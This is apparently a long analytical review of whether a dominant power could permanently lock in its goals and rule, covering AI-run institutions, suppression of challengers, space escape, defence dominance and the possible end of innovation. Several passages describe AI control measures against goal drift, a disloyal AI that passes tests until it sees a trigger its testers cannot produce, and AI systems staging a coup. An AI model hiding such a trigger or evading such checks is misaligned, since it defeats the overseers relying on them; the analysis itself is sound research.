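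### Changing without becoming something else

A dominant power therefore has to adapt as its environment changes, or it will lose its dominance. But adapting may gradually turn it into something its founders wouldn't recognise, which is still dominant but has lost whatever they wanted to lock in.

When a dominant power adapts its strategy, its goals may shift slightly as a side effect, and these shifts could add up. Suppose the power moves its strategy by 1 point a year, and each point also shifts its goals by a hundredth of a point. After a million years, shifts in random directions will typically have moved its goals about 10 points, while shifts that all go the same way will have moved them 10,000 points.

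Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI could change its methods without changing its goals. Past rulers couldn't do this reliably because they had to rely on successors, who often disagreed with them, or on written instructions, which leave out too much. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. An AI institution could instead store whole minds that hold its goals, either AI systems or emulated human brains, and consult them about new cases.

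Digital error correction would keep these stored minds intact and can also protect computation. The institution breaks a calculation into steps, performs each step on several machines, and passes on the most common answer. If each machine has an independent 1% chance of getting a step wrong, a majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time and a majority of five 0.001% of the time. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*, so this remains practical even for enormous calculations.

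But error correction protects only against faulty storage and arithmetic. An AI system that works perfectly could still change its goals because of something it learns, and it has to learn to deal with a changing world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that an AI's goals might not be a separate component that stays fixed while the rest of it learns. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AI may do the same. The meaning of the concepts that define a goal could also change as the AI's understanding improves.

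Their answer is to give less power to AI systems that have learned a lot and more to those that have hardly changed. For a difficult case, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Because the briefing could influence the verdict, the institution briefs several copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies can also advise on how to brief further copies, and then discuss their conclusions.

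Systems that do everyday work can return often to a tested state. Some jobs, such as research, take too long for that. A system doing research would instead have supervisors, which are copies of itself that spend much less time on the subject and have to approve each new idea. The supervisors might not understand everything the researcher does, but they could stop it from doing anything disastrous.

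The institution also needs to tell drift from learning, since a mind that has learned something relevant ought to change its verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift. The first is that the new verdict plainly contradicts the stated goal. The second is that a less informed copy of the mind, given an accurate summary of the reasoning, is sure that it breaks a rule that should never be broken. The third is that the verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the mind heard the arguments.

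A majority vote among AI judges can correct for drift that is effectively random. If 11 judges each have an independent 10% chance of having drifted on some question, a majority will have drifted only about 0.03% of the time. But a vote doesn't help if the same argument misleads them all.

Testing can also miss a disloyal AI, which might behave well until it encounters a signal that its testers can't produce but that it can easily recognise, such as the prime factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest extra supervision whenever the AI receives an unprecedented input, and tools for reading its internal reasoning. Both measures depend on technology that might not work well enough, but Finnveden and his colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could eventually build AI that it can largely understand.

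If a question produced disagreement that nobody could explain, a cautious institution could settle for a safe but imperfect answer and keep its AI systems away from that question from then on. It could go further and halt all progress in philosophy, or even in technology. That would largely remove the risk of drift from learning, but it would return the institution to the first half of the dilemma. Halting progress lowers *k* in the tracking model, which is safe only if the environment has almost stopped changing too. For example, a civilisation that halted technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

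Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about keeping goals stable than about preserving information or fending off threats. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They also assume that people will first be able to build AI that reliably pursues an intended goal, which they call an unsolved problem. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

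### Whether competition keeps selecting goals

New technologies have often favoured particular values, so a power whose goals never change could end up at a disadvantage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this history but argue that it matters only while rival groups are roughly equal in strength. They think a new technology is very unlikely to favour a weak group's values so strongly that the group could overpower a dominant coalition able to produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes. They also expect goals to affect behaviour less in AIs than in humans, because AIs with very different goals would find the same methods useful.

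In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that MacAskill confuses two ways in which values could stop changing. A single immortal power could take over the world and impose its values, or competition in a stable world could make the fittest values the most common without anyone choosing that result.

Hanson objects that immortality makes neither a takeover nor stable values likely. Biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. He also doubts that AI would have the "value modularity" that would let its goals stay fixed while everything else about it changed, which challenges the separation of goals from methods. The procedures in *AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, partly address this challenge, since restored originals and supervisors are meant to work even if the goals of individual AI systems drift.

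Hanson's example of software that rots supports only half of his case. An unchanged program can stop working because the systems around it have changed. It has failed to keep up with its environment, but what it was built to do has not changed. Firms and nations are better evidence that values change, but they are made up of people who die and leave, and an institution made of copied AI systems would not be.

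Hanson's other main objection is to the takeover itself. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires one AI to improve so suddenly that it overpowers everybody else, which he considers unlikely. He also warns that attempts to prevent bad values from winning could backfire. MacAskill would like the world to limit competition while people reflect on what they value, but a central body strong enough to do that could lock in its own values. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a body than under competition.

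In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi's corresponding worry is an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

The rise of farming is a historical example of competition spreading a way of life that most people would probably have rejected if they could have made the choice together. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and usually won when the two fought over territory. But early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases.

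Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong cooperation between states could do the same without a single government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what the others did.

If competition is certain to decide the future without a world government, cooperation or strong defence, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of the three comes about. Suppose a world government has a 40% chance, cooperation has a 40% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence has a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25%. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be roughly 79% to get this below 1%. Assadi doesn't defend any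 particular estimate. The calculation also gives no minimum if competition might turn out harmlessly without any of the three.

Many countries keep policies that put them at a disadvantage, such as Assadi's example of restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suggests that technology changes too fast for competition to weed out such policies before conditions change again, so they can persist even if competition is still strong. If technology slowed down, a leader could keep up more easily, but competition would have time to eliminate these policies, and small disadvantages would have more time to matter.

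Preserving its goals could put a dominant power at a disadvantage. A power that checks every new AI system for loyalty expands more slowly than one that skips the checks. Suppose North has 99% of the world's resources and its less careful rivals have 1%. If the checks slow North's growth to 9.9% a year while its rivals grow by 10%, North would lose its majority after about 5,050 years, even though its goals never changed. If everyone ran out of room to grow before then, North would keep its majority.

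Karnofsky thinks continued military competition could make the long-run future predictable even if no government controlled it, because the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings would populate most of the galaxy. On that view, a type of competitor could become permanent, rather than any particular power.

The two sides disagree about more than one premise. Hanson argues that an AI's goals would change as it learned and that one power is unlikely to take over. Assadi accepts that AI might preserve goals indefinitely, but argues that we can't be confident competition will end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a power can adapt without changing its goals, and they assume uncontested dominance from the start. In the example of North and its faster-growing rivals, they would expect North to use its 99% to stop the other 1% from growing.

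## Whether a dominant power can prevent new competitors

In the models of entry, newcomers arrive at a rate the leader can't influence. But a power that ruled the whole world might be able to bring that rate close to zero.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A world government wouldn't count if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach of Earth. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it "might be perpetually stable".

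A singleton's stability comes partly from its definition, which includes the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton that always used this ability would last forever. But a world government without it would look like a singleton until somebody seriously challenged it.

### The argument for suppression

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* begins with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and wants to keep power for as long as possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that nobody under its rule could overthrow it.

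Loyal AI labour matters because past rulers depended on people who could stop cooperating. Coups often succeed because the army or the security forces join in or stand aside. If AI did every job that an institution's survival depended on, a strike or a mutiny couldn't bring the institution down, and its opponents would have to actively harm it.

The institution would therefore have to watch for harmful actions. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having a separate AI watch each of eight billion people 24 hours a day would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about 7% of 2022 output.

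Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that such intensive monitoring would be necessary. They think the institution would mainly have to stop others from escaping into space and from acquiring enough military power to threaten it. It might also have to suppress a few ideas or technologies. One of these could be better AI, because a watcher may not understand what a much more capable system is doing. In that case, the institution would have to stay at the forefront of AI or forbid everyone else from surpassing its level.

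They consider this part of their case solid, apart from some doubt about cybersecurity. A world that depends on one centralised system might be vulnerable to an attack that a more divided world would survive.

Uncontested dominance may be hard to achieve. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the path to a lasting totalitarian regime involves "multiple unlikely steps", starting with control of a substantial fraction of the world. Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

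### A thousand challenges a century

Suppose 1,000 serious challenges arise per century and the power stops 99.99% of them. In 1,000 years it faces 10,000 challenges, so its chance of surviving them all is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Lasting much longer requires a far lower failure rate:

| Share of challenges that succeed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
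| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 0.005% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 90% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 10 billion | Practically 100% | 99.9% | 37% |

These failure rates may be easier to achieve than they look. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a serious attempt would probably take many steps, each of which might expose it. If a plot takes ten steps and the watchers have an independent 60% chance of noticing each one, about one plot in 10,000 succeeds. If they have an 85% chance, about one in 170 million succeeds, which would give the power a 94% chance of lasting a million years.

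An invention could undo this security. If it cut the number of steps in a plot from ten to five, watchers who notice 60% of steps would, by the same calculation, miss one plot in 100. About ten plots per century would then succeed, and the power would last ten years on average. To prevent this, the power would have to notice the research behind the shortcut, or improve its monitoring before anyone used the shortcut.

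The power could also learn from its mistakes and lower its failure rate, but its opponents could learn from the same incidents. It would also have trouble knowing how safe it was. After stopping 10,000 challenges in a row, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 3,300 would succeed. To be as confident of a rate below one in 100 million from experience alone, it would have to stop 300 million in a row, which would take 30 million years at ten a year. It could practice on simulated challenges, but only on the kinds it had thought of.

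A dominant power could also reduce the number of challenges it faces. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it because their rulers would have designed them to. Most would be AI systems, and the rulers might also be able to choose the preferences of biological children. Rulers who were certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch anyone. The danger would then be a design mistake, which could make a whole generation disloyal at once.

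Growth in the population or in the number of settlements would probably produce more challengers, so the share that succeeded would have to fall faster for dominance to be permanent.

### Getting away

A challenger could escape any monitoring on Earth by leaving the planet. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival, so a challenger would not need to send much.

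Escapers who started with a billionth of the dominant power's resources and doubled them every year would catch up in 30 years if the power did not grow, but never if the power grew at the same rate. A power that halts growth to keep itself stable therefore has to be especially sure that nobody escapes.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a country far behind the world's leading economy could overtake it without leaving the solar system, by being the first to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

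Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think escape from the dominant institution would probably stop being a threat once it controlled all the accessible resources in space. By then, the institution might have branches in galaxies too far apart to communicate. They suggest giving every branch the same fixed rules for settling differences if two of them meet.

They consider alien civilisations the exception most likely to upset a locked-in future, because aliens could already be stronger than the institution at first contact. The models they cite suggest that humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that ruled such an isolated cluster would never face outsiders again, so its risk from them would be zero because of physics rather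 than a modelling assumption. It would still eventually run out of usable energy.

### When rulers block inventions

A dominant power could also forbid inventions that might help a challenger. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask when a ruler would do this. In their model, a ruler can adopt a new technology at no cost. It raises output, and therefore tax revenue, but may make the ruler easier to remove. The technology could enrich rival groups, for example, or cause unrest in places where the ruler hasn't stationed troops.

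Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, and the cost of doing so is partly random. Suppose an invention raises output by 10%, and the ruler has a built-in advantage of µ after adopting it or 3µ after blocking it. The ruler's chance of keeping power is ½ + µ after adopting it and ½ + 3µ − 0.1 after blocking it, capped at 100%. The 0.1 is subtracted because citizens know that a new ruler would adopt the invention.

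| Built-in advantage (µ) | Chance of keeping power after adopting | Chance of keeping power after blocking | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Adopt |

The weakest ruler adopts the invention because citizens would probably remove a ruler who didn't. The middle ruler blocks it because 10% more revenue doesn't make up for the lower chance of keeping power. Even so, this ruler has a 30% chance of losing power in each period. Whoever takes over adopts the invention and then blocks the next one. Blocking therefore lengthens reigns but doesn't make them permanent.

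In this model, the strongest ruler never falls and has no reason to block anything. Permanent rule can therefore coexist with endless innovation, but only because of an assumption that no invention can ever make this ruler easy enough to remove.

Foreign rivals make blocking riskier. Suppose the middle ruler also faces a possible invasion, with an 88% chance of avoiding defeat after adopting the invention and 80% after blocking it. The overall chance of keeping power is then 53% after adopting and 56% after blocking. The extra revenue from adopting now outweighs that small difference, so the ruler adopts. If the foreign threat disappears, the ruler goes back to blocking.

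Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in the nineteenth century, although they call their historical interpretations speculative. Tsar Nicholas I held back industry and railways in Russia for fear of revolution. After Russia lost the Crimean War, his successor built railways and freed the serfs. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Japan's rulers severely restricted foreign trade until Western powers threatened the country, which then industrialised rapidly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that Japan had also almost eliminated guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

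### When there is no outside

A world power would face no pressure from rival countries. Caplan examines this situation in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), arguing that totalitarian states faced a dilemma as long as freer countries existed. If these states allowed contact, their future leaders would see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and would lose faith in the system. If they cut themselves off, they would fall behind and might become easy to defeat.

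A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make it more stable, since avoiding all change is easier than avoiding only dangerous changes. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more secure than those of the twentieth century, because each would have to keep up only with other stagnant societies.

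Bostrom lists other ways the rest of the world limits the damage when one state goes wrong. People can emigrate, foreign technology can spread into the country, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. He suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies within itself to replace some of these safeguards. The more independent those societies were, the more easily one of them could become a challenger.

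Even with no rival powers left, a ruler who blocks an invention loses the revenue it would have brought. Blocking it may also anger citizens who would have benefited, but that matters less to a ruler who doesn't depend on them. Caplan writes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

A regime that suppresses bad news may also fail to see disasters coming. Caplan's example is Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world power wouldn't have to fear invasion, but its officials could be just as afraid to report a fault in its own security.

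### Challengers from within

In *1984*, Orwell lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: foreign conquest, popular revolt, the rise of a discontented middle group, and the loss of its own confidence. A group that ruled the whole world could not be conquered from outside, but it could still fall in the other three ways.

Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mao's eventual successor, Deng Xiaoping, moved towards a market economy. The Soviet Union collapsed after its leaders chose Mikhail Gorbachev, a reformer. In Caplan's view, these systems changed because new leaders, though able to preserve them, were no longer willing to sacrifice the lives and wealth this required.

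Caplan concluded on Econlib (2005) that the most dangerous technologies would be those that helped to solve the problem of succession. Stopping rulers from ageing would be one solution, but it might not keep them in power much longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without ageing, evidently because most lose power in other ways. That doesn't contradict Caplan, who is explaining why regimes change character rather than how long individuals rule.

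MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and fill the leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. However, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that copies of one person could conflict, because human goals are partly selfish and each copy would care about its own happiness. Stalin's copies would presumably also distrust one another, as he distrusted his colleagues.

They therefore expect purpose-built AI systems to be more reliable than copied humans. They add that a dominant institution would have an easier task than most AI developers because it could prohibit more competitive systems. It could then use AI of only human ability and spend heavily on checking it. The institution would keep this advantage only while the prohibition held.

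AI systems that replaced the army could stage a coup, just as the army could. If one in a million turned disloyal, a power with ten billion systems would have 10,000 disloyal ones, but the rest could probably contain them. A flaw shared by all the systems is the greater danger, as it is with backup copies.

The chain of command creates a similar problem. If every AI system takes its interpretation of the institution's goals from one central source, whoever corrupts that source controls them all. Each part of the institution could instead keep its own interpretation, but these may diverge until the parts fight each other. For complex goals, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman lean towards a central source with several interpreters, who have to settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

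A successful coup wouldn't necessarily end the power's dominance. The new rulers would inherit the monitoring system and the loyal AI, and could use them against the next challenger. A civil war that split the power in two would do more lasting damage, because each half would then have an outside rival.

### When defence beats attack

Dominance might also last without anyone suppressing competitors. MacAskill describes a world in which defending territory is so much easier than conquering it that even weak powers can keep what they have. Several powers could then coexist indefinitely, and their shares would depend mainly on what each got at the start.

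He thinks settling space could produce such a world. If the first to reach a star system could keep it, whoever was strongest during early settlement might hold most of the galaxy from then on. A power that held 90% of the star systems would be dominant, and its rivals could keep inventing without being able to take them.

Defence in space may be easy partly because attackers have to stop when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that an invasion fleet bound for another galaxy would have to carry the fuel to slow down. If braking required nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attacker would have to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one, while the defenders would already be there with a galaxy's resources to draw on.

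Weapons that don't have to stop at their target are still hard to aim across intergalactic distances, because the target can move before they arrive. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, considers a laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way. The attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that moved deliberately in the meantime could be almost anywhere, although stars would still be predictable enough to hit.

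Distance gives much less protection near Earth. Light takes only about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon. A space station near the Moon that dodged with the acceleration of a falling stone would be just 33 metres from where an attacker on Earth expected it. The argument that defence is easy between galaxies is therefore a poor guide to the solar system, where any struggle for dominance would begin.

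If defence is easy, a dominant power would also find it hard to suppress new competitors, since rebellious provinces and escaped colonies could defend themselves too. Ideally for the dominant power, attack would be easy until it had eliminated its rivals and defence would be easy afterwards, but its own governors could then defend themselves against it.

Even perfect defence protects only against force. Powers could still merge, break up, trade star systems or give them away, and any of these could change who was dominant. MacAskill accepts that trade and gifts might alter each power's share of star systems, but expects the starting distribution to keep mattering a great deal.

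He also concedes that periods when defence was easy have always been temporary. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until somebody invented a way to overcome them. For a balance of power to last indefinitely, defence would have to keep its advantage through every later invention, or until there was nothing important left to invent.

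## Whether innovation could come to an end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for the point at which important invention is over. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom also conjectured that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided scientific and technological development doesn't stop.

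In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill applies the idea to power. New technologies have often upset existing powers, and this kind of upheaval would stop once people had invented every major technology. He adds that change would slow before then, because less would remain to discover. Technological maturity would remove only one source of disruption, so his case that a regime could become permanent also relies on better forecasting to prevent mistakes and on hegemony or strong defences to deal with outsiders.

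Bostrom's definition is slightly weaker than MacAskill's because it only requires productivity to be close to the maximum. Small inventions would then still be possible, and a small advantage can decide a war between nearly equal sides.

### What permanence requires

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the number of possible technologies is finite, that discovery is slowing, and that discoveries will stop changing who holds power. Permanent dominance requires only the third. Even if invention never ends, the risks to the leader from all future inventions can add up to a finite total, as in the example of the leader who had a 51% chance of taking each next step.

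A limit on the number of possible technologies wouldn't by itself make dominance permanent. If 1,000 major inventions remain and each has a 1% chance of unseating whoever leads at the time, today's leader will almost certainly lose its position before they run out. Whoever leads after the last invention will be safe from new ones, but the risk remains until someone makes that last invention.

Old technologies can also be used in new ways. The rules of chess have barely changed since the nineteenth century, but world champions still lose their titles.

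### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that discovery is slowing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the amount of research going into it. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

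Part of this fall depends on how we measure progress. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues use percentages, so a series of equal improvements looks like a decline in their figures. If productivity has tripled since the 1930s, measuring amounts instead would reduce the fall from a factor of 41 to about 14, which is still large.

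In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) challenge the explanation that ideas have become harder to find. They followed US firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. But firms can patent more without inventing more, so these findings don't settle whether ideas have become harder to find.

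Even if they have, discovery need not end. In the equation Bloom and colleagues use, the growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by A^β, where A is the level of technology. They estimate β at about 3 for the whole economy. Suppose research effort stays constant, β is exactly 3, and technology starts at a level of 1 and grows by 1% in the first year. After t years, its level is (1 + 0.03t)^(1/3). Suppose also that every doubling of technology has a 10% chance of unseating the leader:

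| Time from the start | Level of technology | Yearly growth | Chance that the leader is still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 3.1 | 0.03% | 84% |
| 1 million years | 31 | 0.00003% | 59% |
| 1 billion years | 311 | Practically 0% | 42% |
| 1 trillion years | 3,107 | Practically 0% | 29% |
| Forever | No limit | – | 0% |

Growth here eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, and so does the leader's risk, which is too slow a decline for the lead to be permanent. If technology can't rise above 1,000 times its present level, about ten doublings remain, and the leader has a 35% chance of staying ahead through all of them. Slower growth reduces the leader's risk in each century, but it also delays reaching that ceiling, which would take about 33 billion years at the pace in the table.

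AI could make research effort jump instead of staying constant. In October 2026, OpenAI released many new mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. About 63% of these were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

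Other fields may not speed up as much as mathematics, which needs no factories or clinical trials. If they do, the effect on the permanence of technological dominance depends on how many inventions are left to find. If the number is finite, faster research would bring technological maturity sooner; otherwise, it would only shorten the time between upheavals.

### Physical limits

Some kinds of progress must stop. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years. Another 1,300 years of such growth would require the output of every star in the Milky Way. Growth would have to slow well before then, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light.

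Computation has limits too. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and that if it filled one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits.

A limit on storage means that a kilogram of matter could encode only a finite number of possible designs. But a limit of 10³¹ bits still allows 2^(10³¹) designs, a number with about 3 × 10³⁰ digits, and nobody could ever test more than a tiny fraction of them. So even if the number of possible inventions is finite, invention may never run out in practice.

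Limits on performance matter more, because later designs can't improve much on one that is already near the limit. In record theory, a limit on quality can protect a leader if entrants have to beat the leader by a margin. But rivals can reach the same physical limit, and the leader's dominance would then have to depend on something else, such as owning most of the resources.

Resources would protect a country's dominance better after technological maturity than they do now. Bostrom (2009) notes that technological progress determines long-term economic growth. Without further progress, a poor country could no longer overtake a rich one through better inventions, and would have to acquire more energy, matter or territory.

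### Inventions that make other inventions possible

Innovation might never end if inventions create opportunities faster than people use them up. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman models new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 ideas make 499,500. If a fixed share of the pairs is useful, people will have more promising ideas than they can develop. Weitzman concludes that the limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

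Endless invention wouldn't necessarily threaten a leader. If development capacity is the bottleneck, the power with the most laboratories and AI researchers will make most of the discoveries, which could strengthen its position. The number of pairs of ideas also doesn't show how many are useful, since a growing proportion of combinations could be worthless as ideas accumulate.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, modelled this with a version of the Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with, say, two more of the same colour. If nobody has drawn that colour before, two balls, each of a different new colour, also go into the urn, so each discovery adds to what can be discovered next.

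With these numbers, the number of different colours drawn grows in proportion to the square root of the number of draws, so making ten times as many discoveries takes 100 times as many draws. Discovery would keep slowing but never stop. If each new colour had a 1% chance of unseating the leader, every leader would eventually fall. Tria and colleagues found similar patterns in how new words appear in texts, new pages in people's Wikipedia editing and new songs in their listening records.

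However, the rules of this urn guarantee that every discovery leads to two more. If each discovery instead led to 0.9 others on average, and ten were within reach at the start, innovation would end after about 100 discoveries. If each led to more than one on average, innovation might never end. Nobody knows this average for major technologies, or whether it stays constant.

### Why a finite system repeats itself

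Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) give a formal account of endless novelty in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation...* They start from the fact that a closed system with a finite number of states and fixed, deterministic rules must eventually repeat itself. An example is a row of ten cells, each black or white, in which the present pattern determines the next one. There are 1,024 possible patterns, so within 1,024 steps the row must return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever.

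Adams and colleagues therefore study part of a larger system, such as an organism in its environment. They call its evolution "unbounded" if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation, and "innovative" if it follows a path that no isolated version could. In three versions of their simulations, the rules governing the cells could change depending on the cells and their surroundings together, on the surroundings alone, or on chance. All three produced some unbounded and innovative behaviour, but only the one in which the cells' own state helped to change the rules kept doing so as the system grew.

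"Unbounded" here means lasting beyond a certain time, not forever. If the surroundings are also finite and deterministic, the organism and its surroundings together form a closed system, which must repeat itself too.

Repetition doesn't imply permanent dominance. If North loses the lead to South and regains it within one cycle, the two will keep replacing each other forever without either inventing anything new. If the rules are also reversible, so that each state has only one possible predecessor, the system must eventually return to every state it has been in, including those from before the leader took power. Permanent dominance would then be impossible, though the leader could stay in power for an extremely long time.

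### The multiplication ceiling

It is also hard to tell when a technology has reached its limit. For example, the method children learn at school for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960.

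In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers to about n log n log log n, and conjectured that n log n was possible. Communications of the ACM reports that nobody found a significantly faster method for more than three decades. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed the conjecture in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* pointed out at the time that nobody had proved that an even faster method was impossible.

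OpenAI's October 2026 release included an AI-generated integer multiplication algorithm that needs about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸², or about 10⁻⁵⁵. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that n log n was "widely believed to be optimal", while most of the release's other surprising results "were at least supposed to be true".

Other people raised ε to about 0.0016 within six days, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. The new value is about 10⁵² times the original, which makes this a good example of one discovery making others easier. But for numbers a trillion bits long, an ε of 0.0016 saves only about 0.6% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Harvey still calls the original improvement enormous, because for large enough numbers any fixed power of log n saves more than all the improvements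 between 1971 and 2021 combined.

Experts have also expected progress that turned out to be impossible. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and the best known value of ω before October was about 2.37. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. OpenAI's October release lowered the known value to 9/4, and in November the company proved that ω can't be lower.

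### Ceilings that depend on assumptions

A proof can set a limit on improvement, but only for methods that meet its assumptions. Since 1965, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, has taken about N log N operations for N samples. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a slightly faster algorithm among the October results. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that N log N operations are necessary, but only for calculations that use no constant larger than one.

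In November, OpenAI proved, without that restriction, that about N times the square root of log N operations are both sufficient and necessary. The new limit counts only operations that form a weighted sum of two values, so it excludes the time a computer spends moving data, which dominates in practice.

Similarly, a limit in engineering may apply only to a particular design. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a solar cell made from a single layer of one material could turn at most about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Engineers have since exceeded 47% under concentrated light by stacking layers of different materials. The 1961 calculation is still correct for single-layer cells.

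None of these algorithms is likely to change who holds power. Maier estimates that for a million samples, the new Fourier method could be at most four to five times faster, even with a perfect implementation. But Aaronson expects some future algorithms to break encryption systems now in use, and a state that could secretly read its rivals' messages would gain a great deal. We can therefore learn little about the risk to a leader from the number of discoveries or how much they surprise experts.

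### Signs of maturity

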